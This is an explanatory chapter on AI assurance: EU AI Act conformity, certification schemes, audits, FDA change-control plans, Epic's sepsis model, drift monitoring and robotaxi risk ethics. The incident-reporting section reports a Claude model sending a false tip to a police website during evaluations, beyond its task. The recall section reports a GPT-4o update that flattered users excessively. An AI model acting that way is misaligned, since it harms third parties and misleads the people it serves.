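Most AI has no regulator like EASA. The AI Act fills part of that gap by setting requirements for *high-risk* AI, which includes systems used for hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification, as well as safety components of certain products. Providers of these systems must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and have a quality management system. They must also write technical documentation, build in logging, give instructions to the organisations that use the systems, and design them so that people can oversee them. The systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

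The Act does not apply these duties directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own approval systems, but the EU must take the duties into account when it writes vehicle and aviation rules, as EASA is doing. Medical devices also keep their existing procedure, which often involves an outside assessor.

For most listed uses, the provider checks its own work, and no outsider has to examine the product before it goes on sale. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, reviews its documentation and quality management against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. A buyer can infer from the mark that the provider has accepted legal responsibility for the tool, but not that anyone independent found it accurate. That responsibility matters because breaking these duties can bring a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for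 a large firm.

Providers of systems for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation or emotion recognition may need an assessment by a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out such assessments. Whether they need one depends on the standards they follow. The notified body reviews the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and can examine data and models where necessary.

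European standards bodies are writing *harmonised standards* for the Act. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. A provider of biometric systems may choose to assess its own systems if it applies the standards in full, but while they are missing or incomplete it must use an outside assessor, called a notified body. Finishing the standards could therefore reduce outside scrutiny of biometric systems, which Europe's lawmakers had singled out for such scrutiny.

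The standards were due in 2025 and were late. The first to reach public comment was a draft on quality management, in October of that year. The delay matters because the Act contains few numbers. Until there is agreement on what accuracy is "appropriate" for a hiring tool, each provider sets its own target. The EU has meanwhile moved the deadline for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports.

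The Act covers more of the first part of soundness, having the right requirements, than the aviation and road rules do, because it addresses discrimination and other harms to rights as well as injuries. It also ties the evidence to an intended purpose. It is much weaker on justified belief, because the provider usually writes the requirements, sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result. A mistaken assumption can therefore go through all four steps without review by anyone who has a reason to question it.

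### Buying an independent assessment

Companies can pay for checks that the law does not require. The most general is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI in an organisation. Auditors look for policies, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a procedure for correcting problems. They don't measure how well any particular system works. The certificate therefore supports the belief that the company has a way to choose requirements and collect evidence, but not that it did so competently for any given system.

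In October 2026, BSI added three schemes that examine products more closely. The one for high-risk biometric systems follows the AI Act's procedure for outside assessment, but BSI is still seeking designation as a notified body, so for now the scheme only helps companies prepare. The Dutch accreditation body has accredited DEKRA, a German testing company, to assess the same kinds of system, but in October DEKRA had not announced a designation. A provider could pass either company's review today and still lack the certificate it may need in December 2027.

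BSI's scheme for language models tests a finished application, such as a customer's chatbot with its own prompts, documents and filters. Testers can measure correct answers, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and the quality of summaries. The finished application is the right thing to test because a general-purpose model is hard to assure by itself. The results are direct evidence of how the application performs on the testers' questions, but not evidence that those were the right questions to ask.

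Under the remaining scheme, BSI assesses how a company manages the risks of one product, using a framework from the American standards institute NIST and the international guidance ISO/IEC 23894. The scheme leads to a certificate and the BSI Mark of Trust. The mark means that BSI found the risk management adequate, but a shopper could easily take it to mean that the product is safe. Biometric Update suggests that buyers ask what the assessor examined, against which requirements, who did the work and what the certificate will be recognised for.

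The British government hopes that the AI assurance market will grow. The technology ministry's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (DSIT, 2025) counts more than 524 companies that sell AI assurance in the UK and values their output at about £1.01 billion in 2024. It projects more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, or growth of about 30 percent a year. Independent firms make up a small part of the current market.

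The government is more cautious about quality in its roadmap. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the roadmap states that the UK's national accreditation body does not accredit the existing certifications for AI assurance. Another law firm, Wiggin (2025), explains that the government considered certifying assurance firms but concluded that the market was too young for general requirements. It chose instead to convene a consortium to develop a profession and a skills framework. This is reasonable, because a badly designed certification scheme would lend authority to methods that nobody has validated. For now, buyers have to judge the assessor as well as the product.

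### What early trials of outside assurance found

There is little evidence on whether such assessments work. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed an assessment method and tried it on two real systems. Assessors interview everyone from the organisation's leaders to the system's users, and collect data, code, models and test results. They then grade each stage of the work, from the original idea to monitoring, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". They grade the process and the outcome separately, because either can be good when the other is poor.

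One system labelled business documents at a large private firm. The researchers interviewed four employees and learned that managers had pushed for the tool largely to show they were doing something with AI. The developers had not properly consulted the intended users, who received it badly in testing, and the firm never deployed it. A review of the original idea could have exposed these problems before anyone trained a model.

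The other system was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, and was still in testing. The researchers interviewed seven people there. One user wanted to know how the model would affect the people who needed housing, but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the project, so some knowledge of early decisions was lost when staff left.

These are important problems, and accuracy tests would have found none of them. The trial is still weak evidence for the method. The researchers applied it themselves, to only two systems, and did not interview any of the people seeking housing. They had no comparison group, so they cannot show that another method would have found less, and they did not follow the organisations to see whether anything improved. Six outside experts thought the method would be useful, but they had only seen a ten-minute presentation. PwC,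 which sells assurance, sponsors the university centre that funded part of the work.

The trial also shows the problem of access. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance measurements or documentation, so they could not test the part of the method that grades outcomes. On the method's scale for final reports, such an assessment would presumably get the lowest grade, "inadequate access". Kim and colleagues note that outsiders often struggle to obtain such material unless the law requires disclosure. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, wants policymakers to improve outside assessors' access once a system is in use. Sometimes the client doesn't have the information either. In BSI's research, only 28 percent of business leaders knew what data sources their companies used to train or run their AI models.

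Without access to the system and its data, an assessor is in nearly the same position as the buyer. Interviewing the pedestrian detector's makers can establish that they have a procedure for checking labels. But the assessor has to look at a sample of the images to find out whether the labels are right, and run the detector to find out whether it misses people with bicycles.

*Skill* is harder to supply by law. Experts in the study expected differences in assessors' abilities and judgement to cause errors, and one warned that the consequences could be severe for a high-risk system. An assessor of the housing tool must understand statistics, the agency's work and the law, and be able to question people who know none of the technical terms. One user doubted that people in need of housing would understand the interview questions. British assurance firms also report difficulty finding qualified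 staff. A rigid checklist would make assessors more consistent, but the study found that they had to adapt the questions to each organisation, so some variation is unavoidable.

Companies also have little reason to volunteer for outside assurance. A lawyer at a large car company told the researchers that they could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to it, since internal teams know the business and the system better. Laws can require audits that companies would not otherwise seek. Illinois has passed the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, starting in 2028. But requiring an audit doesn't determine what the auditor may see or whether the auditor has an incentive to be thorough.

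What certifiers require in practice depends partly on who pays them. A certifier usually works for the company it assesses, and that company can hire a different one next year. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same arrangement. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit even when the true level was higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For a random group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not, and the factories then polluted less.

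The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the pay alone contributed. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the safety of a learned system. But the same design would work for many AI audits. A regulator could collect a fee from each developer, assign the auditor and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests. This would make a certificate more informative even if the tests stayed the same, and it does not require a better theory of neural networks.

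## How is soundness kept after the system is in use?

Even an independent auditor with full access to the pedestrian detector can examine only the current version in current traffic, and both will change. Electric scooters were rare in most cities before 2018, so a detector trained on older images would later have encountered riders who stand upright like pedestrians but travel several times as fast. The National Academies call such environments open worlds because new things keep appearing in them, even when the car stays inside its operational design domain. Makers therefore need a permanent routine for noticing new kinds of vehicles, collecting images of them, retraining and retesting the detector, and adjusting how the car plans its path.

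People also adapt to the system. Pedestrians who learn that driverless cars always stop may start stepping out in front of them, and doctors who have had twenty false alarms may ignore the next one. Updating the model is another source of change, since two networks with the same test score can behave differently in conditions the test didn't cover.

Much of the best evidence on how learned systems age comes from medicine, because hospitals have used them for years and often record what later happened to the patient.

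### How AI devices reach American hospitals

In the United States, most AI medical devices need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they go on sale. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counts 1,614 devices on the agency's list in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. None uses generative AI. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the list is incomplete because it contains only devices whose public summaries use AI-related terms.

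By IntuitionLabs' count, about 96 percent of the listed devices (1,553) took the 510(k) route, in which the maker has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This does not require a new trial on patients. Another 40 took the De Novo route, for new kinds of device with nothing comparable on the market, and 21 went through premarket approval, the strictest route. Lunde (2026) warns in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of 510(k) comparisons. If nobody tested the first device properly, a second can reach the market by resembling it and a third by resembling the second, so all three can be on sale without good evidence.

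Lunde searched trial registries and medical journals for the 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, and 3 had been tested for effects on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. Some makers may have run trials without registering them, so these counts are probably a little low.

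Weaker evidence is more common. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 505 of 903 devices had a reported clinical performance study, 218 had none, and the other 180 had no information on whether one was done. Such a study can simply run the device on stored scans, which shows whether it reads them correctly but not whether patients do better.

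Makers recalled 2.6 percent of the devices with a study and 7.8 percent of those without one, but the difference is uncertain because there were only 43 recalls in all. For a typical radiology device, the researchers' model puts the chance of recall within a year at 3.7 percent with a study and 4.9 percent without, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger link, with the odds of a recall 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation. Neither paper shows that missing tests cause recalls, and many recalls may have nothing to do with the AI. Ren and colleagues found that products combining software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1 percent, against 2.1 percent for software alone.

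### Changing a device without a new application

A maker that retrains an authorised device normally needs a new application for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress gave makers another option, the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes future changes in its original application, the FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without applying again. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

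FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar by agency staff, explains the three parts of a plan. The first lists the specific changes. The second gives the methods for each change, including how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It also sets the scores the updated model must reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

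The agency gives three types of change that are generally suitable for an AI device:

- better performance after retraining on new data from the same patient population and the same kind of input
- new sources of input, such as another make of scanner that produces the same kind of image
- use in a particular group within the population the device already covers, once there is enough data on that group

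Every change must keep the device within its intended use. Updates can be automatic or differ between hospitals, but the FDA suggests setting clear boundaries for automatic updates.

The agency's example is a system that highlights possible cancers during imaging. Its plan allows retraining to make it faster, provided that *sensitivity* (the share of cancers it highlights) and *specificity* (the share of healthy tissue it does not highlight) stay above set levels. A retrained version is 20 percent faster and equally accurate, so the maker can release it. The maker would have to apply again to change the dose of the imaging drug, because the plan does not include that change, and would generally have to apply again if the retrained version missed its targets.

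One sensible rule is that the impact assessment compares each modified version with the original device. If each version were compared only with the previous one, and each update could lose one percentage point of sensitivity, five updates could lower sensitivity by five points without failing a comparison.

Pre-set targets stop a maker from choosing a favourable test after seeing the results, but the maker can still keep testing new versions until one passes. Suppose a version that has become worse has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If engineers test 14 such versions, each on new data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51 percent. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or require a second test of any version that passes. It would also set targets for separate groups of patients, since average sensitivity can stay the same while the device gets worse for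 a minority.

Other countries may adopt similar plans. According to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), an international forum of device regulators has published guidance that aims to harmonise the rules for software. But these plans only govern changes the maker chooses to make, and a device can become unsafe without any update if the patient population changes.

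### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis kills many hospital patients, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that uses those records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. They report in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that its *area under the curve* was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figure. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients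 with sepsis.

Epic disputed the findings, and much of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. Epic had used the codes that hospitals use for billing. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers did not say Epic's analysis was wrong but called that definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as a clue, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. The model may never have worked as well as buyers thought, so it failed as much because of poor validation as because of ageing. Hospitals could have found this out earlier by testing it on their own patients.

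Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems just after it went live, while the old version ran silently in the background. The table gives the range across the four:

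| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site, but at least 74 percent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis by the study's definition. The results exclude patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases, so catching 60 percent of the rest means catching about 42 percent of the total.

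The score cutoff needed to catch 60 percent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff, it would have missed many more patients. A hospital therefore can't rely on another hospital's evidence, even for the same product.

The model's measured performance also depends on which scores researchers count. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, but many studies judge it only by each patient's highest score, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. At Emory, the second version had an area under the curve of 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted each hospital visit once, but 0.76 when they counted every score separately. The lower figure better reflects how the model performs when a nurse is deciding whether to act on a current alert.

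### Monitoring when the right answer is late or missing

The sepsis researchers could look up what happened to each patient, but most systems provide no record of outcomes. When the pedestrian detector misses somebody who is safely on the pavement, for example, the car drives on and nobody learns of the mistake.

Engineers can still watch the inputs. A common measure, the *population stability index*, compares each category's share of the test data, p, with its share now, q, and adds up

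(q − p) × ln(q / p)

over all the categories. If night-time encounters rise from 10 to 40 percent, the index is 0.3 × ln 4 − 0.3 × ln(2/3), or about 0.54. Banks use the same index to monitor credit scores and often treat anything above 0.25 as a major shift. This check needs no right answers and works immediately. But it can raise an alarm over a harmless change, and it misses changes in what the inputs mean. If a new infection makes patients with the same temperature and pulse much sicker, the inputs look normal while the predictions get worse.

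*Proxy outcomes* are events that tend to accompany errors. A car maker can count how often its cars brake hard just after first detecting someone, which suggests that they detected the person late. A hospital can count how often doctors override the model. Proxies are easy to measure, but people's behaviour can distort them. For example, overrides may fall because the model has improved or because doctors have stopped checking it.

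Even a recorded diagnosis can be distorted once doctors act on the alerts. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as a case only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and there were signs of organ failure. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents organ failure, it looks like a false alarm. An alert may also look correct when it prompts a culture and antibiotics for someone whose organs are failing for another reason. A hospital could separate these effects by randomly choosing which patients' alerts to show doctors, but it would need a strong ethical justification for hiding the others.

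The most direct method is *sampled review*, in which experts check a random selection of cases. The sample has to include cases where the system raised no alarm, because those include the ones it missed. At Michigan, about 2 percent of the patients without an alert developed sepsis. A reviewer who read 500 of their records would expect to find about ten missed cases, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate would be about 1 to 3.7 percent. A sample of that size could reveal a collapse in performance, but not a gradual decline.

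These limits matter because the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before medical devices that use generative AI are sold, in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The agency raised the question in an August 2026 discussion paper (FDA, 2026) because the devices' possible inputs and outputs are too varied to test exhaustively. The monitoring could include repeated benchmark tests, sampled review by clinicians and checks for declining performance, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). Makers might also have to monitor the general-purpose model underneath their product, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper is not policy, and comments closed in October.

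The trade is reasonable only if monitoring finds problems quickly and somebody then acts on them. Lee and colleagues suggest a safer version, in which the authorisation expires unless the maker supplies confirming evidence by a deadline. This would keep the burden of proof on the maker after the sale.

### Updating the guarantees

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate, continuously updated estimate for each situation. They divide the operational design domain by conditions such as weather and time of day, and count the detector's successes and failures in each combination. With no prior opinion about the detector, the estimated success rate in a situation is

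(successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2).

Adding two to the denominator keeps the estimate cautious when data are scarce. After one failure and no successes, the estimate is 1/3 rather than zero, and the method marks it as highly uncertain.

The car can't always identify which situation it is in. If it estimates an 80 percent chance of fog and a 20 percent chance of clear weather when the detector misses someone, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the fog count and 0.2 to the clear-weather count. It then combines the estimates for each situation into an overall figure, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

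The researchers tried this on a modern object detector and a large set of American street images:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall rate hides the poor result in fog. Only 22 people appeared in that situation, but the 95 percent interval for the rate there is still roughly 8 to 45 percent, so the detector is almost certainly worse there unless most of the 22 were in the same few images. The makers could forbid driving in fog at dawn and dusk, or first collect more images of those conditions.

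This is a clear improvement on a single average, but the test used stored images in which people had already marked every pedestrian. On the road, the method would need another source of correct labels. Later frames could provide some of them. If the detector misses a person at 40 metres but finds them at 15, the later detection reveals the earlier miss, but this doesn't work for people the detector never finds.

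The method also gives old data the same weight as new data, which is a serious weakness in a tool for detecting change. Suppose a detector has missed 100 of 10,000 people in some situation, and then its miss rate jumps from 1 to 10 percent. After another 1,000 people, the total would be 200 misses in 11,000, or only 1.8 percent. Counting only the latest 1,000 people would reveal the jump, but would leave almost no data for rare situations such as fog. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this problem and plan to work on it. They also note that the number of situations grows quickly as conditions are added, so a realistic list of conditions would produce too many, and that the method can't detect a situation nobody listed.

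Such estimates could feed into a *dynamic safety case*, which Denney, Pai and Habli proposed in 2015. An ordinary safety case is a document that reviewers approve once, whereas a dynamic one has measurements and limits that engineers attach to its claims and assumptions. For example, the claim that the test data represent the city's streets could depend on night-time encounters staying below 15 percent. If they exceed that limit, the claim and every conclusion that relies on it are in doubt, and the makers must collect new evidence or restrict the car's use until they have it. Zheng and colleagues would treat specifications similarly, as numbered versions that change along with the model, its data, its operating conditions and the evidence from use.

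The idea is good, but someone has to control the updates. A maker under pressure could raise the limit to 45 percent instead of retesting the detector. The FDA's change control plans partly solve this, because the regulator approves the limits in advance and the maker cannot relax them alone. Automatic updates would work best if new data could suspend a claim at once but only a reviewer could restore it.

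### Reporting incidents

Some failures are discovered only when somebody reports them, and existing reporting systems miss many. Ren and colleagues searched an American database of problems with medical devices and safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled AI devices. Some reports may have used a different product name, but a regulator relying on these sources would have had the same difficulty finding them.

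New laws require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from 1 January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The reporting period starts when the developer learns of the incident, so a shorter deadline doesn't make detection faster.

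Detection can be slow. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, Fortune reported in October. It was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic found in its own evaluations and internal use. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

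The tip did little harm and probably would not count as a critical safety incident under either law, since both definitions focus on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. But the police saw only a worthless message, with no obvious sign that an AI model had sent it. Anthropic was in a much better position to trace the tip, and still took two months to detect and report it. A company that rents the model and keeps fewer records could easily take longer or never find out. Developers can shorten the delay by automatically checking every action an agent takes outside its test environment, or they can prevent such actions altogether. Anthropic chose to prevent them by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations.

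### Withdrawing a system

The maker usually decides whether to recall a medical device, although the FDA can order a recall when a device is likely to cause serious harm. A recall is often a correction, such as a software update, that leaves the device in use. Lee and colleagues found 182 recall events affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

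Regulators can act faster when they control a permit. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, about three weeks after one of the company's driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change their software. It later admitted filing a false report about the crash to influence a federal investigation, so regulators can't always rely on the operator's account.

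A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every user at once. OpenAI began removing an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, three days after releasing it, because the new version flattered users excessively. A developer cannot withdraw a model whose weights anyone can download, because copies remain on other people's computers.

Hospitals and other buyers can also stop using a product, but they need a reason to look for problems and enough staff to replace it. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model, four years after the outside study and three years after Epic released a better version.

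## Whose well-being must the standard protect, and how much risk is tolerable?

A regulator who takes a driverless fleet off the road has to decide how much harm is too much and whose harm counts. Engineers have a long-standing answer to the second question. The *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of NSPE, an American professional society, requires them to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If an employer overrules an engineer in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must tell the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The code is weaker on the environment, only encouraging engineers to follow the principles of sustainable development.

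Governments have used wider wording for AI. The Australian Government's voluntary *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019) state that AI systems should benefit individuals, society and the environment, and ideally future generations. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, include societal and environmental well-being among seven requirements. The EU AI Act's *Recital 27*, which calls the seven non-binding, describes this requirement as developing and using AI sustainably and for the benefit of all human beings, while monitoring its long-term effects on individuals, society and democracy. The guidelines also count "other sentient beings" as stakeholders, as quoted in PANELFIT's *Societal and environmental well-being*.

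The wider wording adds a duty to benefit society. A driverless car that injured nobody but was useless would satisfy a duty to protect the public, but not this one.

### Who bears the effects

Many people bear the effects of a robotaxi that uses the pedestrian detector, and most of them never agreed to it:

| Affected party | Possible gain | Possible harm | Agreed to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Safer or cheaper travel | Crashes, loss of privacy | Usually |
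| Pedestrians and cyclists | Fewer careless drivers | Crashes, cameras that film them | No |
| People in other cars | Fewer careless drivers | Crashes | No |
| Local residents | Cleaner air | Blocked streets, loss of other transport | No |
| Taxi drivers | Retraining, if somebody pays for it | Loss of work | No |
| Data labellers | Wages | Low pay, poor conditions | Partly |
| Miners and chip workers | Wages | Injury, pollution | Partly |
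| Maker and operator | Profit | Lawsuits, damaged reputation | Yes |
| Future generations | Safer roads | Environmental damage | No |

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, identify many of these groups for an imagined robotaxi service. They leave open how far the list should extend up the supply chain and into the future. A short list is easier to manage, but they warn that it can become "wilful myopia".

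Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, argue that assurance generally overlooks harm done while companies build a system. One of their examples is cobalt mining in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which produces over 70 percent of the world's cobalt and where an estimated 40,000 children work in the mines. Laptops need cobalt too, and Thomas and colleagues treat the fact that the problem isn't specific to AI as a reason to adapt the supply-chain checks that other industries already use. Their argument is convincing, but a system's maker has far more influence over some of these harms than others. It can set the pay of the people who draw boxes around pedestrians in training images, but it may not know which mine supplied the cobalt for its chips.

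### Three tests on one example

Car safety standards often treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Somebody has to decide how much risk is reasonable, and the three common tests for this can give different results for the same system.

Suppose 100 people a year die on the roads of a city with a million inhabitants, 80 of them in cars and 20 on foot. Robotaxis then replace ordinary cars. Deaths in cars fall to 50, but pedestrian deaths rise to 30, so the total falls to 80.

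The first test is a *positive risk balance*, which requires less harm overall than human drivers cause. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that in 2017 a German ethics commission made this a condition for licensing automated vehicles. The robotaxis pass this test because 20 fewer people die each year.

The second test requires the new system to be *no worse than the present one*. If it applies only to the total, it is almost the same as the first test. But a 2020 European Commission report on automated vehicles, which Koopman and Widen also describe, applied it to each category of road user. The robotaxis fail this version because pedestrian deaths rise by half.

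The third test requires risk to be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, published by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides risks into three regions. Those in the top region are unacceptable, those in the bottom are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if they are ALARP. For members of the public, the usual British boundaries between these regions are yearly risks of death of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. If everyone in the city walks, the average pedestrian risk rises from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 33,000, which is in the middle region. The makers must therefore adopt any further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

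Suppose a heat-sensing camera would prevent 8 of the 30 pedestrian deaths, at a cost of £24 million a year for the whole fleet, or £3 million per death prevented. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the camera. ALARP would probably require it, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. With the camera, 22 pedestrians would still die each year. That is more than 20, so the system could pass the ALARP test and still fail the second.

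The city would also need several years of data to apply the tests with confidence. With one year of figures before the change and one after, the fall in deaths in cars would be clear, but chance could easily explain both the rise in pedestrian deaths and the fall in the total. If the same yearly numbers persisted for three years before and three after, chance would be unlikely to explain any of the changes. The city should also check how much people walk. If they walk twice as far after the change, 30 deaths would mean a lower risk per mile than 20 did before.

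### Should the city accept these robotaxis?

The main argument for accepting them is that refusing would mean 20 more deaths a year. Nobody can name the people the robotaxis would save, but their deaths matter as much as those of the additional pedestrians killed. Most people also walk as well as travel by car, and someone who does an average amount of each has a 20 percent lower risk of death under the new system.

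Suppose instead that the city already had robotaxis, with 50 deaths in cars and 30 on foot. Few people would support a return to human drivers that saved 10 pedestrians but killed 30 more people in cars. This suggests that some of the resistance to the robotaxis comes from attachment to the present system.

Koopman and Widen report an even lower bar, a 2017 argument by Kalra and Groves that being 10 percent safer than human drivers should be enough for cars to be deployed. They also describe a more extreme view, that deaths may rise for a while if this speeds up the development of much safer cars. That view is much harder to defend, because people on the road today would certainly face more risk for a benefit that may never arrive.

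The main argument for refusal is that people who walk because they can't afford a car would bear more risk so that people in cars could bear less. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives its starkest hypothetical case of this, in which wealthy robotaxi riders face no risk of death while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. Total deaths fall, but the pedestrians have good reason to object. They are already more vulnerable than people in cars, and the Commission's 2020 report suggested that automated vehicles should reduce such inequalities instead of adding to them.

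A rise in one group's deaths can also indicate a defect that the maker could fix. Koopman (2024) therefore defines risk to include patterns of losses as well as individual losses. For example, if most of the additional pedestrian deaths happen at night, the detector probably needs better night images or a better camera. A regulator that looks only at total deaths would have no reason to require either improvement.

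An improvement in the total can also come from something other than the automated driver. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which automatic emergency brakes reduce crashes in new cars while the automated driver makes the same cars more dangerous. They cite an analysis of one driver-assistance feature whose early users had an estimated 11 percent more crashes with it on than with it off. If the robotaxis' advantage comes from their brakes, the city could save more lives by putting the same brakes in ordinary cars. The comparison should therefore include the best practical alternative as well as the present system.

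Koopman also predicts that the public will reject automated cars that concentrate harm on vulnerable people. This may well be true, and a backlash could delay technology that saves lives. But this prediction does not show that public anger would be justified, so it is a weaker argument than the one about fairness.

The city can usually do more than approve or refuse robotaxis. Suppose it bans them from the streets with the most pedestrians, and 62 people then die in cars and 20 on foot each year. No group is worse off than before, although 2 more people die each year than with unrestricted robotaxis. That increase seems reasonable if it avoids putting pedestrians at greater risk to make other people safer. The ban would be much harder to justify if it led to 15 additional deaths. Outright refusal makes sense only if the makers have not shown that they looked for such alternatives.

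The example is invented, and real robotaxis don't necessarily shift risk this way. Waymo's rate of injury crashes with cyclists, who are also vulnerable, is far below that of human drivers.

### An assurance case for ethics

Porter and colleagues extend the assurance case from safety to ethics. In their method, called PRAISE (principles-based ethics assurance), the top claim is that a system's use will be ethically acceptable for a stated purpose in a stated place. They define this to mean that no affected party could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. For a robotaxi, the steps would be as follows:

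1. The team describes the car, the service, the streets and the people who use them.
2. It lists who benefits and how, with evidence of how likely and how important each benefit is. Hoped-for benefits cannot justify real risks.
3. It lists who could come to harm, including harm from discrimination, loss of privacy, lost work and environmental damage. It then shows how the makers have reduced each risk and will monitor what remains.
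4. It examines limits on people's control over their own lives. For instance, a woman travelling alone at night may not want the car to pick up a group of drunk men. People also need a way to stop or avoid a car that malfunctions.
5. It combines the results to see whether the distribution of benefits, risks and limits on control is fair.

Transparency supports every step, because people cannot challenge a claim if they lack the information behind it.

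In the fifth step, the team first looks for unacceptable combinations, such as a group that bears risk for no benefit, or for very little benefit and no compensation. It then checks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities, for example by excluding disabled passengers. Finally, representatives of the affected groups and experts from several fields discuss the whole distribution. They compare their intuitions, their principles and the practical facts, and propose changes until everybody can accept the result. For the imagined service, these changes might include public data on air quality, safer street design for vulnerable pedestrians and retraining for taxi drivers.

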